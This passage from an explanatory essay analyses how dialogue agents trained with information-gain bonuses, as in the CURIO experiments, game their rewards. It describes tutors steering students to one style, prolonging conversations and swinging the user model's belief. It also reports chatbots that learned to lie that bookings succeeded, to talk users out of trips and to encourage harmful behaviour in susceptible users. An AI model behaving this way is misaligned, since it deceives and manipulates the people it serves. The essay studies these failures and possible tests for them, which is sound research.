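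The tutor then asks, "Or would you rather hear the story?", and gets another polite "yes". The two answers are equally strong evidence in opposite directions, so the user model correctly returns to 50%, and the tutor earns 0.511 nats. Five such pairs of questions earn 4.4 nats, over six times the limit. Every update follows from the previous belief and the assumed reliability, and only the assumed reliability is wrong.

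An agent can learn such tricks without understanding them, and Wan and colleagues did observe sharp shifts in agents trained with InfoGain.

### Testing whether a belief moves too much

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turned the martingale property into a statistical test that requires no knowledge of the evidence a person saw. They measure movement by the sum of squared changes in a belief p and uncertainty by p(1 − p), which is highest at 50%. For a Bayesian, the expected movement over any period equals the expected reduction in uncertainty:

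E[Σ (p_{t+1} − p_t)²] = p₀(1 − p₀) − E[p_T(1 − p_T)]

For a single step from p to p′, movement minus uncertainty reduction equals (2p − 1)(p − p′). The factor 2p − 1 does not depend on the new evidence, and p − p′ averages zero for a martingale, so movement and uncertainty reduction are equal on average. The tutor's first honest answer moves the belief by 0.4, so the movement is 0.4² = 0.16, and uncertainty falls by the same amount, from 0.25 to 0.09. For the second answer, both quantities average 0.035.

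The test's arithmetic applies directly to dialogue agents, although Augenblick and Rabin do not use it for them. In the ten-turn conversation that earned 16.2 nats, the movement is 0.16 for the first turn and 0.64 for each of the nine swings, for a total of 5.92. The uncertainty falls by only 0.16, so the belief has moved 37 times as much as the reduction in uncertainty would justify.

One such conversation is enough to cast doubt on whether the belief is Bayesian. A Bayesian who starts at 50% has an expected total movement of at most 0.25. Because movement cannot be negative, it can exceed 5 at most 5% of the time. Augenblick and Rabin prove that the same 5% limit holds for a cutoff of 2.07, and their numerical calculations suggest that the lowest valid cutoff is near 1.31. The swinging belief's movement reaches 2.08 after four turns, just above the proven cutoff.

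For less obvious cases, a monitor would average over many conversations. Augenblick and Rabin note that the identity also holds when KL divergence measures movement and entropy measures uncertainty. CURIO's designers could therefore compare the averages of two rewards they already compute, InfoGain and DiffEnt. Without discounting, these averages should be equal if the user model's beliefs are Bayesian. A higher average for InfoGain would mean that the agent is being rewarded for belief movement that leaves the user model no more certain.

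Such an excess would be evidence of bad updating, but the agent may not have caused it. Augenblick and Rabin tested the forecasts of more than 3,000 people on nearly 300 geopolitical events and found 20% more movement than the reduction in uncertainty justified, though no trained agent was trying to move their beliefs. Overreacting to new evidence or giving too little weight to prior knowledge produces excess movement. A language model that gives too much weight to the latest message could show the same pattern even with an honest tutor.

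Random error also adds movement. In Augenblick and Rabin's model of such error, the excess per step is twice the error's variance, so errors with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points add 0.02 per turn. Over ten turns they add 0.2, nearly as much as the 0.25 that an honest conversation can justify in total. A designer would learn more by comparing the same user model's excess under the original policy and under the trained one. A rise during training would suggest that the policy has learned to exploit the user model's mistakes.

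The test can also miss manipulation completely. When the belief is 50%, the factor 2p − 1 is zero, so any single step from there passes. Suppose a tutor pushes every student's estimate from 50% to 10% stories in its first message and leaves it there. Movement and uncertainty reduction are both 0.16, as they would be for an honest answer, but the user model is now wrong about half of the students.

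Augenblick and Rabin point out that adding the true outcome to the end of a series exposes many beliefs that would otherwise pass the test. This is easy when training with simulated users, because the designer knows each user's type. In the example, adding the true outcome moves the belief from 10% to 100% for half of the students and from 10% to 0% for the rest. The average total movement becomes 0.57, when only 0.25 is justified. The average would be exactly 0.25 if the tutor asked its 90% reliable question and left the belief where the answer put it.

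### Riggable and influenceable learning

Unlike a tutor that makes the estimate swing, the tutor that pushes every estimate to 10% gains when the user model settles on a convenient type. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) analyse this incentive in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, for an agent that is learning what its reward function should be while it acts to maximise it.

Their example is a child who will become either a banker or a doctor and decides by asking one parent. Becoming a banker earns a reward of 10 if that is the right career, and becoming a doctor earns 1 if that is. Whether the child is learning anything depends on how the parents would answer:

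- If the parents are certain to agree, their shared answer is a fact about the world, and asking either one reveals it. Armstrong and colleagues call this learning process uninfluenceable, because the right reward function depends only on the environment and not on what the agent does.
- If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the child has a 50% chance of each career whichever parent it asks. The process is unriggable, meaning that no policy changes the expected result. It is still influenceable, because when the parents would disagree, the choice of parent determines the career.
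- If the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", and the child knows this, the process is riggable. The child picks a career by picking a parent.

A riggable process can lead an agent to accept a loss that no reward function justifies. Suppose asking the mother lowers the child's reward by 1, whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 is more than the 1 it would get as a doctor. Yet if the career were fixed, asking her would be the worse choice in either case. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never accepts such a loss.

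They also trained agents by trial and error in a small grid, where every step reduced the reward by 0.1 and the agent could visit a parent before collecting either money or a stethoscope. They treated the mother's answer as correct. When both parents would say "doctor", the agent learned not to ask. Without an answer, its learning process treated both careers as equally likely, so going for the money was worth 4.9 by its own estimate but −0.1 under the correct reward function. An agent that already treated the mother's answer as settled went for the stethoscope and earned 0.9.

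These agents received no information-gain bonus. They had an incentive to steer or avoid learning only because one answer was easier to satisfy. A conversational agent could face the same incentive if its task reward favours one kind of lesson, and an information-gain bonus would also reward it for moving the belief in that direction.

The proof of the limit on the bonus uses only the martingale property. Armstrong and colleagues show that an unriggable process has this property under every policy, so if the user model's belief were unriggable, the expected total KL bonus could not exceed the starting entropy. A belief that the tutor can change at will is riggable, because its expected next value depends on what the tutor writes.

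But an unriggable belief may still have nothing to do with the user. Suppose a tutor tosses a coin and, depending on the result, makes the user model certain that the student prefers either stories or hands-on work. If this were the only way to move the belief, its average would stay at 50% and the bonus would reach its limit of 0.693 nats, even though the belief would reflect only the coin toss.

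Armstrong and colleagues give a similar case in chess. A coin toss decides which colour the agent plays, and the agent's goal is for that colour to win. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the goal so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. Each goal still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But the agent has an incentive to reverse the goal, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

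With enough possible environments, any unriggable process has the same expected rewards as some uninfluenceable one. But the equivalent process can involve reward functions the designer did not have in mind, so this result is less reassuring than it may seem. In the example of the child with two independent parents, the construction adds reward functions that mix the banker and doctor rewards.

Armstrong and colleagues' remedy is to define the target by what would have happened without the agent's interference. If an agent is told to maximise the reward that somebody will write in an envelope in an hour, it can gain by writing the note itself. Forging the note doesn't help if the agent must instead maximise the reward that somebody would have written had it never been switched on, because the forgery reveals nothing about what the original would have contained. In the grid, the agents with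 this kind of target treated the mother's answer as correct.

Armstrong and colleagues expect that almost any process people can modify while it runs will be riggable, so a designer who wants to rule out rigging has to decide a great deal in advance.

By this standard, the true user type in CURIO is a good target, since Wan and colleagues assume that it stays fixed during the conversation. An exact posterior over it would be uninfluenceable, because the tutor could choose which evidence to gather but could not change the user type that the evidence was about. CURIO's weakness is that it uses the user model's output in place of that posterior.

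### Ideal knowledge-seekers and the delusion box

If manipulation pays because the agent's belief is flawed, an agent with perfect beliefs should have no use for it. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) examines a version of this idea using a delusion box, an imagined device that lets an agent replace its own observations with anything it likes. An agent rewarded through its observations can use the box to give itself high rewards, but an ideal agent that seeks only knowledge gains nothing by deluding itself.

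The result depends on how the agent measures knowledge. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) compares an entropy-seeking agent, which favours observations to which it gave a low probability, with an information-seeking agent, which maximises the expected KL divergence between its old and new beliefs about which environment it is in. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that random noise distracts the entropy-seeking agent from finding out which environment it is in. Orseau, Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter introduced the information-seeking design in 2013 to handle environments with real randomness.

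The tutor example shows why an information-seeking agent gains nothing by deluding itself. Suppose the tutor wears a headset that replaces every reply from the student with the word "stories". The tutor knows what the headset does, so it is certain it will hear "stories" whichever type the student is. P(o | u) is then the same for both types, the belief does not move, and the expected gain is zero. The expected gain is also zero if the headset plays "stories" or "hands-on" at random. A tutor that did not know what the headset did might try it on to find out, but it would have no reason to keep wearing it once it knew.

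This argument depends on strong assumptions. The agent must evaluate each action by the information it expects to gain under its own beliefs. Those beliefs must be exact posteriors over a set of possible environments that includes some with a headset. The ideal agents in this literature consider every computable environment, which no real computer can do exactly. The agent's actions must affect its beliefs only by producing observations, which the agent interprets correctly. The argument does not cover an agent that can edit its stored beliefs directly.

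CURIO's policy meets none of these conditions. It does not calculate its expected information gain, and its reward depends on another model's belief. A leading question therefore has the same effect as a headset that the user model does not account for. The tutor has largely determined the reply, but the user model treats it as evidence about the student, and the policy receives the bonus.

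## What agents trained on these bonuses did

Wan and colleagues compared their six reward formulas on Education Dialogue, a task much like the tutor example. A language model teaches a topic to a simulated student who prefers either stories or hands-on activities. Teachers trained with the grounded rewards adapted to their students better than a teacher trained without a bonus, while those trained with the ungrounded rewards earned the bonus but ignored what their students wanted.

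### A task reward that ignores the student's style

The task comes from a dataset of simulated lessons that Lior Shani and colleagues introduced in 2024. The teacher, the simulated student and the reward model are all versions of Gemma 2B, while the user model is Gemma 7B. The reward model isn't given the student's preferred style when it scores the finished lesson, so a lively hands-on lesson can get a high score even if the student wanted a story.

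The standard method trains the teacher on this task reward alone, and that teacher already exploited the gap. It settled on a style that Wan and colleagues call "role-playing video", which merges different ways of teaching. No student in the task prefers this style, but the reward model gave it spuriously high scores.

To compare two teachers, Wan and colleagues showed Gemini, Google's larger language model, a conversation from each and asked which was better. They did this separately for personalisation, meaning how well the teacher adapted to the student's real preference, and for conversation quality, including coherence. Two equally good teachers would each win about 50% of the time. In the table, the opponent is always the standard method's teacher.

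| Reward | Result against the standard method | What the teacher learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| DiffLogAcc | Won 75.95% on personalisation and 54.43% on quality | Adapt to the student's style |
| Acc | Did significantly better on personalisation | Adapt, but prolong the conversation |
| Ent | Won 0% on personalisation with one type of student and 100% with the other | Teach everyone in one style and prolong the conversation |
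| DiffEnt | Won 0% on personalisation with one type of student and 96% with the other | Teach everyone in one style |
| InfoGain | Won 6.96% on personalisation and 0.95% on quality | Make the predicted type shift sharply between turns |

The smallest number of comparisons that could produce all four percentages for DiffLogAcc and InfoGain is 316. With that many, DiffLogAcc would have won 240 on personalisation, far too many to be luck, and 172 on quality. If the two teachers were equally good, DiffLogAcc would win 172 or more about 6% of the time. The evidence that it improved quality is therefore weaker than Wan and colleagues' phrase "significantly higher" implies, though the result does suggest that the bonus did little damage. If Gemini judged each pair of conversations twice, once in each order, there were only 158 pairs and the evidence is weaker still.

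Except for DiffLogAcc, the bonuses generally lowered conversation quality, although the "Diff" rewards lowered it less. The abstract of the NeurIPS 2025 version describes the method as "maintaining conversation quality", but this depends on the choice of reward.

The win rates also depend on a weak baseline, because the standard method's teacher gave everyone much the same lesson. A teacher could therefore win most comparisons on personalisation and still misjudge many students. The share of students who got a lesson in their own style would measure personalisation more directly.

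The later paper *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026) uses the same formula as DiffLogAcc for a different task, training a language model to play Twenty Questions. The reward for each turn is the logarithm of the ratio of the right answer's new probability to its old one.

### One style for every student

If the two types of student were equally common, the overall win rates on personalisation would be 50% for Ent and 48% for DiffEnt, so both teachers would look about as good as the standard one. The results for each type show that each teacher suited one type almost perfectly and failed the other completely.

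Wan and colleagues published a conversation that shows how this happened with DiffEnt. The student asks to learn through stories, but the teacher switches to hands-on work and insists on that style. Wan and colleagues call this controlling behaviour and say the policy tries to make the user model classify the student as one particular type, instead of adapting to the student's actual type.

The user model takes the whole transcript as input, so the student's request is only one piece of evidence. Suppose the request raises the belief in stories to 90%, and each later sentence about building or trying something multiplies the odds of hands-on work by 1.5. The teacher could then move the belief to 90% hands-on by writing eleven such sentences itself.

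The teacher could have earned the same total DiffEnt bonus by accepting this student's request, because the user model would have ended up just as certain. The bonus alone therefore does not explain why the teacher learned to steer the student instead.

One likely reason is that a single teaching style is easier to learn. A teacher that adapts to each student has to recognise the student's preference and know how to teach in both styles, while one that steers students needs only one kind of lesson. Wan and colleagues make a similar suggestion, describing policies that promote preferences that are easier for them to cater to. The reward model may also give higher scores to hands-on lessons, or the user model may recognise them with more confidence. Repeating the training from different random starting points would help to separate these explanations. If some of the teachers settled on stories,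 the choice of style would probably be an accident of training.

DiffLogAcc penalizes the same script on average. If the teacher pushes the belief that the student prefers hands-on work from 50% to 99%, it gains 0.683 with a hands-on student but loses 3.912 with a story-lover. With equal numbers of both, it loses an average of 1.614 per conversation. DiffEnt would give it 0.637 in every case.

*Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026) introduces InfoReasoner, a language model trained to look up documents before answering a question. The paper first defines the value of a search as the fall in entropy over the model's possible answers, but notes that this measure can reward a model for becoming confidently wrong, for example after reading a misleading document. For training, it instead uses the rise in the log probability of the correct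 answer. The warning is based on the formula, and the paper does not report an agent trained on the entropy version failing in this way.

### Longer conversations

Acc and Ent led to a different exploit. Both bonuses reward a confident belief on every turn, so the teachers trained on them learned to prolong their conversations.

The incentive is large because Wan and colleagues multiplied every intrinsic reward in this task by 9.0. Suppose the user model gives the student's true type a probability of 90%. Without an offset, each extra turn of small talk earns the teacher 0.9 × 9, or 8.1, from Acc. Even if the designer first subtracts 0.5 from the probability, so that a 50% belief earns nothing, the extra turn earns 3.6.

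Agents can exploit even a reward based on the student's true type. Acc rewards the teacher each turn according to the probability assigned to that type. The teacher trained on Acc adapted better than the standard one, but it also collected more reward by spending extra turns with a student it already understood, because Acc rewards the same knowledge repeatedly. DiffAcc avoids this by rewarding only changes in that probability.

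InfoReasoner avoids the problem differently, by rewarding the average information gain per search. An extra search raises the bonus only if its gain exceeds the average of the others. The trained model's responses were about 30% shorter than those of Search-R1, a comparable system without the bonus. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of averaging, but it shows that rewarding information gain at every step doesn't necessarily make responses longer.

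### Sharp shifts in the predicted type

InfoGain produced the worst teacher of the group. In 316 comparisons with the standard method, its win rates would amount to 22 wins on personalisation and 3 on quality. Wan and colleagues explain that the policy learned to cause sharp shifts in the predicted user type from one turn to the next, which InfoGain rewards.

The results for the two types of student support this explanation over steering. A teacher that pushed everyone towards hands-on work would have done well with the students who wanted it, as the entropy-trained teachers did with one type, but InfoGain's teacher did badly with both. If the types were equally common, its overall win rate of 6.96% means it won at most 14% of comparisons with either.

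But alternating between stories and activities does not obviously explain why the teacher lost 93% of comparisons on personalisation. If its stories and activities were good, it would suit every student about half of the time, whereas its opponent gave everyone the same merged style, which no student preferred. The alternating teacher would probably lose often on quality, because its lessons would lack continuity, but such a lopsided loss on personalisation suggests that the conversations had broken down more generally.

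The published examples don't show how the teacher trained with InfoGain behaved, because the appendix of the July 2025 version contains conversations from the standard method, DiffLogAcc, Acc and DiffEnt, but none from InfoGain. The teacher may have asked leading questions in alternating directions, switched between teaching styles, or written confusing text that happened to produce a different inference from the user model each time. Leading questions would distort what the student says, while switching styles or writing confusing text could change the user model's belief even if the student said nothing new.

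### Whether the bonus was simply too large

The weight of 9.0 is another possible explanation. Wan and colleagues used the same weight for all the rewards in Education Dialogue, even though their ranges are very different. With a starting probability of 50% and γ = 1, an agent can earn at most 0.5 from DiffAcc and 0.693 from DiffLogAcc or DiffEnt over a whole conversation, before weighting. InfoGain has no such limit. In Exercise Recommendation, they gave InfoGain a weight of only 0.1.

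The next table shows what the same changes in a belief over two types would earn from InfoGain at each weight.

| Change in belief | Weight 9.0 | Weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Most that honest learning can earn on average, starting from 50% | 6.2 | 0.07 |
| One swing from 90% to 10% | 15.8 | 0.18 |
| Ten turns: 50% to 90%, then nine swings between 90% and 10% | 146 | 1.6 |

The effect of these bonuses depends on the scale of the reward model's scores. If a designer chose the scale so that an honest bonus of about 6 would supplement the task reward, a bonus of 146 would outweigh both that reward and the penalty that keeps the policy's language close to the original model's. The teacher would then have little incentive to stay coherent, which would account for its quality score.

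The two explanations are compatible. Swinging explains what the bonus rewarded, and the weight explains how much good teaching the teacher gave up to earn it. They predict different results at a smaller weight, though. If the weight was the main problem, a teacher trained on InfoGain at a weight of 0.1 should hold sensible conversations and cause few swings. If the formula was the main problem, the teacher should still cause more swings than the original policy, even if its conversations remain readable. Wan and colleagues could test this by training on Education Dialogue with several weights and recording the user model's belief after every turn.

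InfoReasoner trained a three-billion-parameter model with its grounded bonus at six weights and tested each version on seven sets of questions, which gives a rough idea of how the weight affects such a bonus.

| Weight of the bonus | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 29.9% |
| 0.2 | 32.7% |
| 0.4 | 31.5% |
| 0.6 | 34.6% |
| 0.8 | 30.4% |
| 1.0 | 32.0% |

*Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* concludes that too much emphasis on information gain harms performance, but its figures support this only loosely. Accuracy rises and falls twice as the bonus's weight increases, which suggests that chance differences between training runs account for part of the pattern. Even the largest weight gave better results than no bonus. Nothing in these results resembles InfoGain's collapse, though the two settings are very different. The search agent has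 a correct answer to aim for, whereas the teacher's task reward ignores the student.

The CURIO paper's conflicting results are another reason for caution about InfoGain. In the April 2025 version, InfoGain beat the standard method by 74% to 26%. In the July version, the standard method won the same comparison almost every time. The July version does not explain the reversal. Changes in the weight, the length of training, the user model or the standard method's teacher could each have contributed.

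The result changed so much between the two versions that it is poor evidence of how often InfoGain fails. The July experiment shows that a policy can learn to produce large shifts in belief when a designer rewards them, but the April result suggests that this does not always happen, or that the comparison with the standard method does not always reveal it. A teacher could beat the standard method on personalisation and still earn part of its bonus from unnecessary swings in belief. The evidence for steering is stronger, because steering appeared with two different rewards and a published conversation shows it directly.

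### Students who agree too easily

The simulated students made these exploits easier. In the published conversations, they tend to accept whatever the teacher proposes, even when it conflicts with their assigned style, and their agreement gives the user model false evidence.

Suppose the teacher suggests hands-on work three times to a student who prefers stories, and the user model treats each reply as 90% reliable. If the student agrees 85% of the time, independently each time, the user model has a 94% chance of ending up favouring hands-on work. If the student agrees only 20% of the time, the chance is 10%. Repeating the suggestion would therefore earn bonuses steadily from agreeable students, but with stubborn ones it would usually leave the user model favouring stories.

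An ungrounded reward could still be high for the second outcome, because the user model's confidence would be high either way. But the teacher could no longer choose the answer in advance. Its questions would reveal the student's preference, although the teacher might then ignore it.

Simulated users also tend to reveal too much. *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes an "easy mode" in which they volunteer details unprompted, while real users tend to withhold them until asked. This can raise an agent's success rate above what it achieves with people. It also makes it hard to distinguish an agent that merely asks many questions from one that makes the user willing to answer.

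When a student discloses a preference early, a teacher agent trained on InfoGain loses most of the reward available from honest learning. If the student's first message states a preference for stories and the user model becomes 99% certain of it, honest learning can add an average of only 0.056 nats over the rest of the conversation. Swinging that belief to 1% yields 4.503 nats, so the teacher has far more to gain from reversing the belief than from asking good questions.

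The 2026 paper proposes a disclosure gate, a rule that makes what the simulated user reveals depend on how the agent behaves. Researchers can switch the gate off to measure its effect. Instructions alone may not produce such a user. The frontier model GPT-5.3, when prompted, kept up the gated behaviour only while it could read the gate's information during the conversation. The trained simulator got the behaviour from synthetic examples, and the behaviour almost disappeared when the researchers removed them.

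A gated student, who withholds a preference until the teacher earns some trust, would better test whether CURIO's teachers learn to ask. But such a student could still say yes to every leading question, so testing for steering would also require simulated students who object, and keep objecting, when a lesson does not suit them.

No human students took part in the CURIO experiments, so the effect of the exploits on people is unknown. Some people would correct the teacher, and others would leave, ending the extra reward from a prolonged conversation. Others might go along with a confident teacher out of politeness, much as the simulated students did. Gemini's verdicts are not a substitute for human students' opinions, because a judge reading a transcript doesn't have to learn from the lesson.

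### A smaller bonus in health coaching

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of the Education Dialogue experiment. The closest follow-up, Ozolcer and Bae's *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025), uses a much weaker bonus. It simulates a health coach whose users each belong to one of four hidden types, defined by high or low health literacy and high or low self-efficacy (confidence in one's own ability to cope).

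The coach's language model stayed fixed. A separate policy decided only whether to use a tool, such as a web search, and whether to answer briefly or in detail. During the first two turns, the policy received a bonus for any fall in the entropy of the belief about the user's type, with a weight of 0.1 or 0.2. A rise in entropy cost nothing:

bonus = max(0, H(old belief) − H(new belief))

In a long conversation, a policy could exploit this formula by moving the inferred belief back and forth. If the belief in one of two types moved from 90% to 50% and back, the first move would incur no penalty and the second would earn 0.368 nats, so every round trip would increase the total bonus. The two-turn limit prevents this because the policy has to use a turn to raise the entropy before it can lower it again. With four types, the bonus can therefore total at most ln 4, or 1.386 nats, which is 0.277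 at a weight of 0.2.

The share of conversations that reached their goal rose from 93.5% without the bonus to 96.5% at the smaller weight and 97% at the larger one. The coach also identified the user's type earlier, after about 5.7 and 5.9 turns instead of 6.4. Ozolcer and Bae take this as support for a short period of questions before the coach adapts to the user.

Better knowledge of users' types is unlikely to explain why the coach with the larger bonus weight succeeded most often. It identified the correct type 4.5% of the time, compared with 5% for the coach without a bonus and 7.5% for the coach with the smaller weight. Guessing among four equally common types would be right 25% of the time. The success rates are all multiples of half a percentage point, which would fit 200 simulated conversations for each policy. In that case, the rise from 93.5% to 97% would be only seven more successes,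 which could be chance.

The study also does not show that a small bonus is safe from manipulation. Ozolcer and Bae did not use reinforcement learning to train a complete agent on the bonus, so no policy could have learned to exploit it over thousands of conversations. The study included a pilot in which seven students rated 280 of the coach's responses, but Ozolcer and Bae tested the bonus only on simulated users.

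## Changing the user instead of the estimate

A tutor can also change the user model's belief by changing the student's actual preference. If a student who preferred stories comes to prefer hands-on work after a few lessons, a user model that predicts the new preference is correct. But in the controlling behaviour seen in Education Dialogue, the belief changed while the student's assigned preference stayed the same. An observer would struggle to tell the two cases apart, because in both the tutor pushes one style, the student goes along with it, and the user model comes to assign high probability to one preference.

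### What each reward pays for

Suppose the user model's probability for one style rises from 50% to 90%. The table shows what the tutor earns if it learns the student's preference, misleads the user model, or changes the student. The values are in nats, with γ = 1.

| Reward | A question reveals that the student prefers stories | The user model wrongly settles on hands-on work | The student really comes to prefer hands-on work |
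|---|---|---|---|
| DiffEnt | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.368 |
| InfoGain | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.368 |
| DiffLogAcc, using the student's original type | 0.588 | −1.609 | −1.609 |
| DiffLogAcc, using the student's current type | 0.588 | −1.609 | 0.588 |

DiffEnt and InfoGain give the tutor the same reward for learning a student's type, for deception about it, and for changing it. Measuring the reward against the student's original type removes the reward for deception, but it also penalizes the tutor when a student genuinely changes their mind. Updating the type when the student changes fixes that, but then the tutor earns as much for changing a student as for understanding one. It can earn more if the user model can reach 99% confidence about a hands-on student but only 90% about a story-lover. Converting a story-lover into a hands-on student then earns 0.683, while learning the original preference earns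 0.588.

The limit on honest bonuses also assumes that the user's type stays fixed. Suppose a suggestible student gave one honest answer and then really changed preference on each of the next nine turns. The user model would be right every time, so checking its accuracy would not reveal a problem, but InfoGain would still give the same 16.2 nats as if the belief had swung without any change in the student's preference.

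### A simulated student who cannot change

In CURIO's education task, the simulated student's prompt names a preferred style, which nothing in the procedure can change. The user model's instructions also state that the preference stays consistent throughout the conversation. Wan and colleagues list static traits among the limitations of their method.

In the published DiffEnt conversation, the student who asked for stories and games ends by thanking the teacher for a great time "learning this way". A human student who said this might be polite, or might have come to like interactive lessons. In the experiment, the student is still labeled a story-lover either way. The case in the last column of the table therefore never occurs in training, so the good results of the grounded rewards don't show whether an agent would try to change real people.

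Real users do not have a labelled type. Wan and colleagues suggest that developers could train a user model on people's behaviour and final choices, such as clicks. But users make their final choices after the conversation has influenced them. If a tutor talks a story-lover into clicking on a hands-on course, the click will look like evidence that the tutor discovered a preference for hands-on work. The tutor could rig even a perfect estimate of such a type by influencing the type itself.

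A user model may also miss real changes. *HorizonBench*, a 2026 benchmark of long-term personalisation, found that language models handled a changed preference worse when the conversation only implied the change than when the user stated it.

### Recommenders that make their users easier to predict

Researchers encountered this problem earlier in recommender systems. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, consider a news service that predicts what its readers will click. It can improve its score by making better predictions or by changing its readership until clicks are easy to predict. The readership can change because individual readers develop new interests or because some readers leave. A tutor could likewise become more certain about its students by boring those who love stories until they quit, without changing any student's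 preferences.

Krueger and colleagues built both effects into a simulated news service. Showing an article increased the reader's interest in its topic, and readers who disliked the top article visited less often. The recommender, a small neural network, was trained only to predict the current click, so its own training did not reward it for influencing later readers. The researchers then added population-based training, in which 20 recommenders learn in parallel and copies of the best periodically replace the worst. Accuracy rose faster, but readers' interests also drifted faster and further. When compared at equal accuracy, recommenders trained this way caused more drift only if they were right more than 60% of the time.

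Some drift was inevitable in this simulation, so the experiment shows only that selecting for performance can increase it. In CURIO, the incentive exists without an outer round of selection because the policy already learns from rewards on later turns.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues tried to predict such drift before deployment and penalize it. They trained a model on records of past choices to estimate how users' preferences would change under a new recommender. They then scored its recommendations by three sets of preferences: the user's preferences at the time, the user's initial preferences, and the preferences the user would have developed with a recommender that chose at random. They call the last of these "natural preference shifts".

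The simulated users made more predictable choices under some preferences than under others, so a recommender could get more reward when users had the more predictable preferences. The table compares two recommenders trained by reinforcement learning, one for engagement alone and one for the sum of the three scores.

| Preferences used for scoring | Trained for engagement | Trained with the penalty |
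|---|---|---|
| Current | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| With random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 6.33 | 16.05 |

The first recommender scored very well under the preferences it had helped to create, but slightly below zero under the preferences users started with. The second recommender avoided this but got about 30% less engagement, a larger drop than the paper's phrase "slightly lower" suggests. Its higher sum is unsurprising, because it was trained on that sum. Carroll and colleagues also designed the simulation so that manipulation would be rewarded, and they tested no real users.

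### Chatbots trained on users' approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) provide the closest evidence from language models in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The reward was approval, with no information-gain bonus, but the agent could increase it by misleading users or by changing what they wanted.

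In one of their tasks, the chatbot moved from the first method to the second. A user asks it to book a trip, but the booking tool fails. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded, which users could not check. The researchers then used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove conversations it judged harmful from the training data. This stopped the lying, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Users who no longer wanted to travel had no failed booking to complain about. A tutor could change tactics in the same way if its designer checks only that the user model's belief is accurate.

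In another task, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, because simulated users who went ahead enjoyed the experience and gave better ratings afterwards. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this set-up is unrealistic.

In simulated therapy conversations, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in users who would reward harmful advice, even when they made up only 2% of the population, and it gave the others appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model. CURIO is meant to teach an agent to work out what kind of person the user is, and that skill would help the agent find the people it can influence. A monitor that averaged over all students could easily miss the effect.

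Because the users were simulated, these results are limited evidence about people. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), another study of models optimized for simulated audiences, notes that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalize fabricated information. Such knowledge would help a traveller with no ticket, but it would do less to protect someone who has come to agree with the chatbot. Williams and colleagues found that training over as many as ten steps was unstable and produced no significant increase in harm compared with one or two steps, so long conversations remain largely untested.

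### How much conversations change people

Experiments show that language models can change people's views, although none of the models tested learned to do so from an information-gain bonus. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had 4,088 Americans each talk to one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Most discussed policy proposals, while a control group chatted about travel. Nobody told the models to persuade, yet about 44% of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that models trying to persuade did better than expert humans in four experiments, in which participants were not told whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

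Less is known about how long the changes last. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found effects that were still present about two weeks later, but only 53 people took part, and 47 of them returned for the follow-up.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, ran a longer and much larger trial. They assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of Llama-3.1-70B that were relationship-seeking to different degrees, and had them talk to the models every weekday for four weeks. Relationship-seeking versions left people sadder when conversations ended, by about 6 points on a 100-point scale, and more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, with no discernible benefit to psychological or social health. Because the researchers set the models' behaviour directly,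 the trial shows that a chatbot can change what people want, but not that a model would learn to do so through training.

Personal information could make such influence more precise. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns of "preference laundering", in which a system gradually shifts a user's preferences towards its own objectives and then appears to serve the user by satisfying the altered preferences. Kirk and colleagues found that giving the model access to earlier conversations had no effect on people's ratings of how engaging, likeable or helpful it was. This is some evidence that personalisation does not always make a chatbot more appealing, but the ratings did not measure whether personalisation made the chatbot better at changing preferences.

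### Which preferences should count

If the student's preference can change, the designer has to decide which version of the student the tutor should serve. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the usual reinforcement learning model so that the agent's actions can change the person's preferences as well as the state of the world. Each set of preferences has its own reward function. Sometimes no policy is best under all of them, and the designer must then choose which reward function to use.

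The tutor example shows how much depends on the choice. Suppose a student values each story lesson at 0.6 and each hands-on lesson at 0.2. After three hands-on lessons, the student comes to value hands-on lessons at 0.9 and stories at 0.2. The tutor can teach ten lessons in either style.

| Preferences used to score the lessons | Ten story lessons | Ten hands-on lessons |
|---|---|---|
| The student's at the time of each lesson | 6.0 | 6.9 |
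| The student's at the end | 6.0 | 9.0 |
| The student's at the start | 6.0 | 2.0 |

Scoring each lesson by the student's preferences at the time, much as recommenders learn from clicks, favours converting the student. Scoring by the student's final preferences favours it even more, because the student's early reluctance no longer counts. Carroll and colleagues compare this second method to standard training from human feedback, in which people judge responses after reading them.

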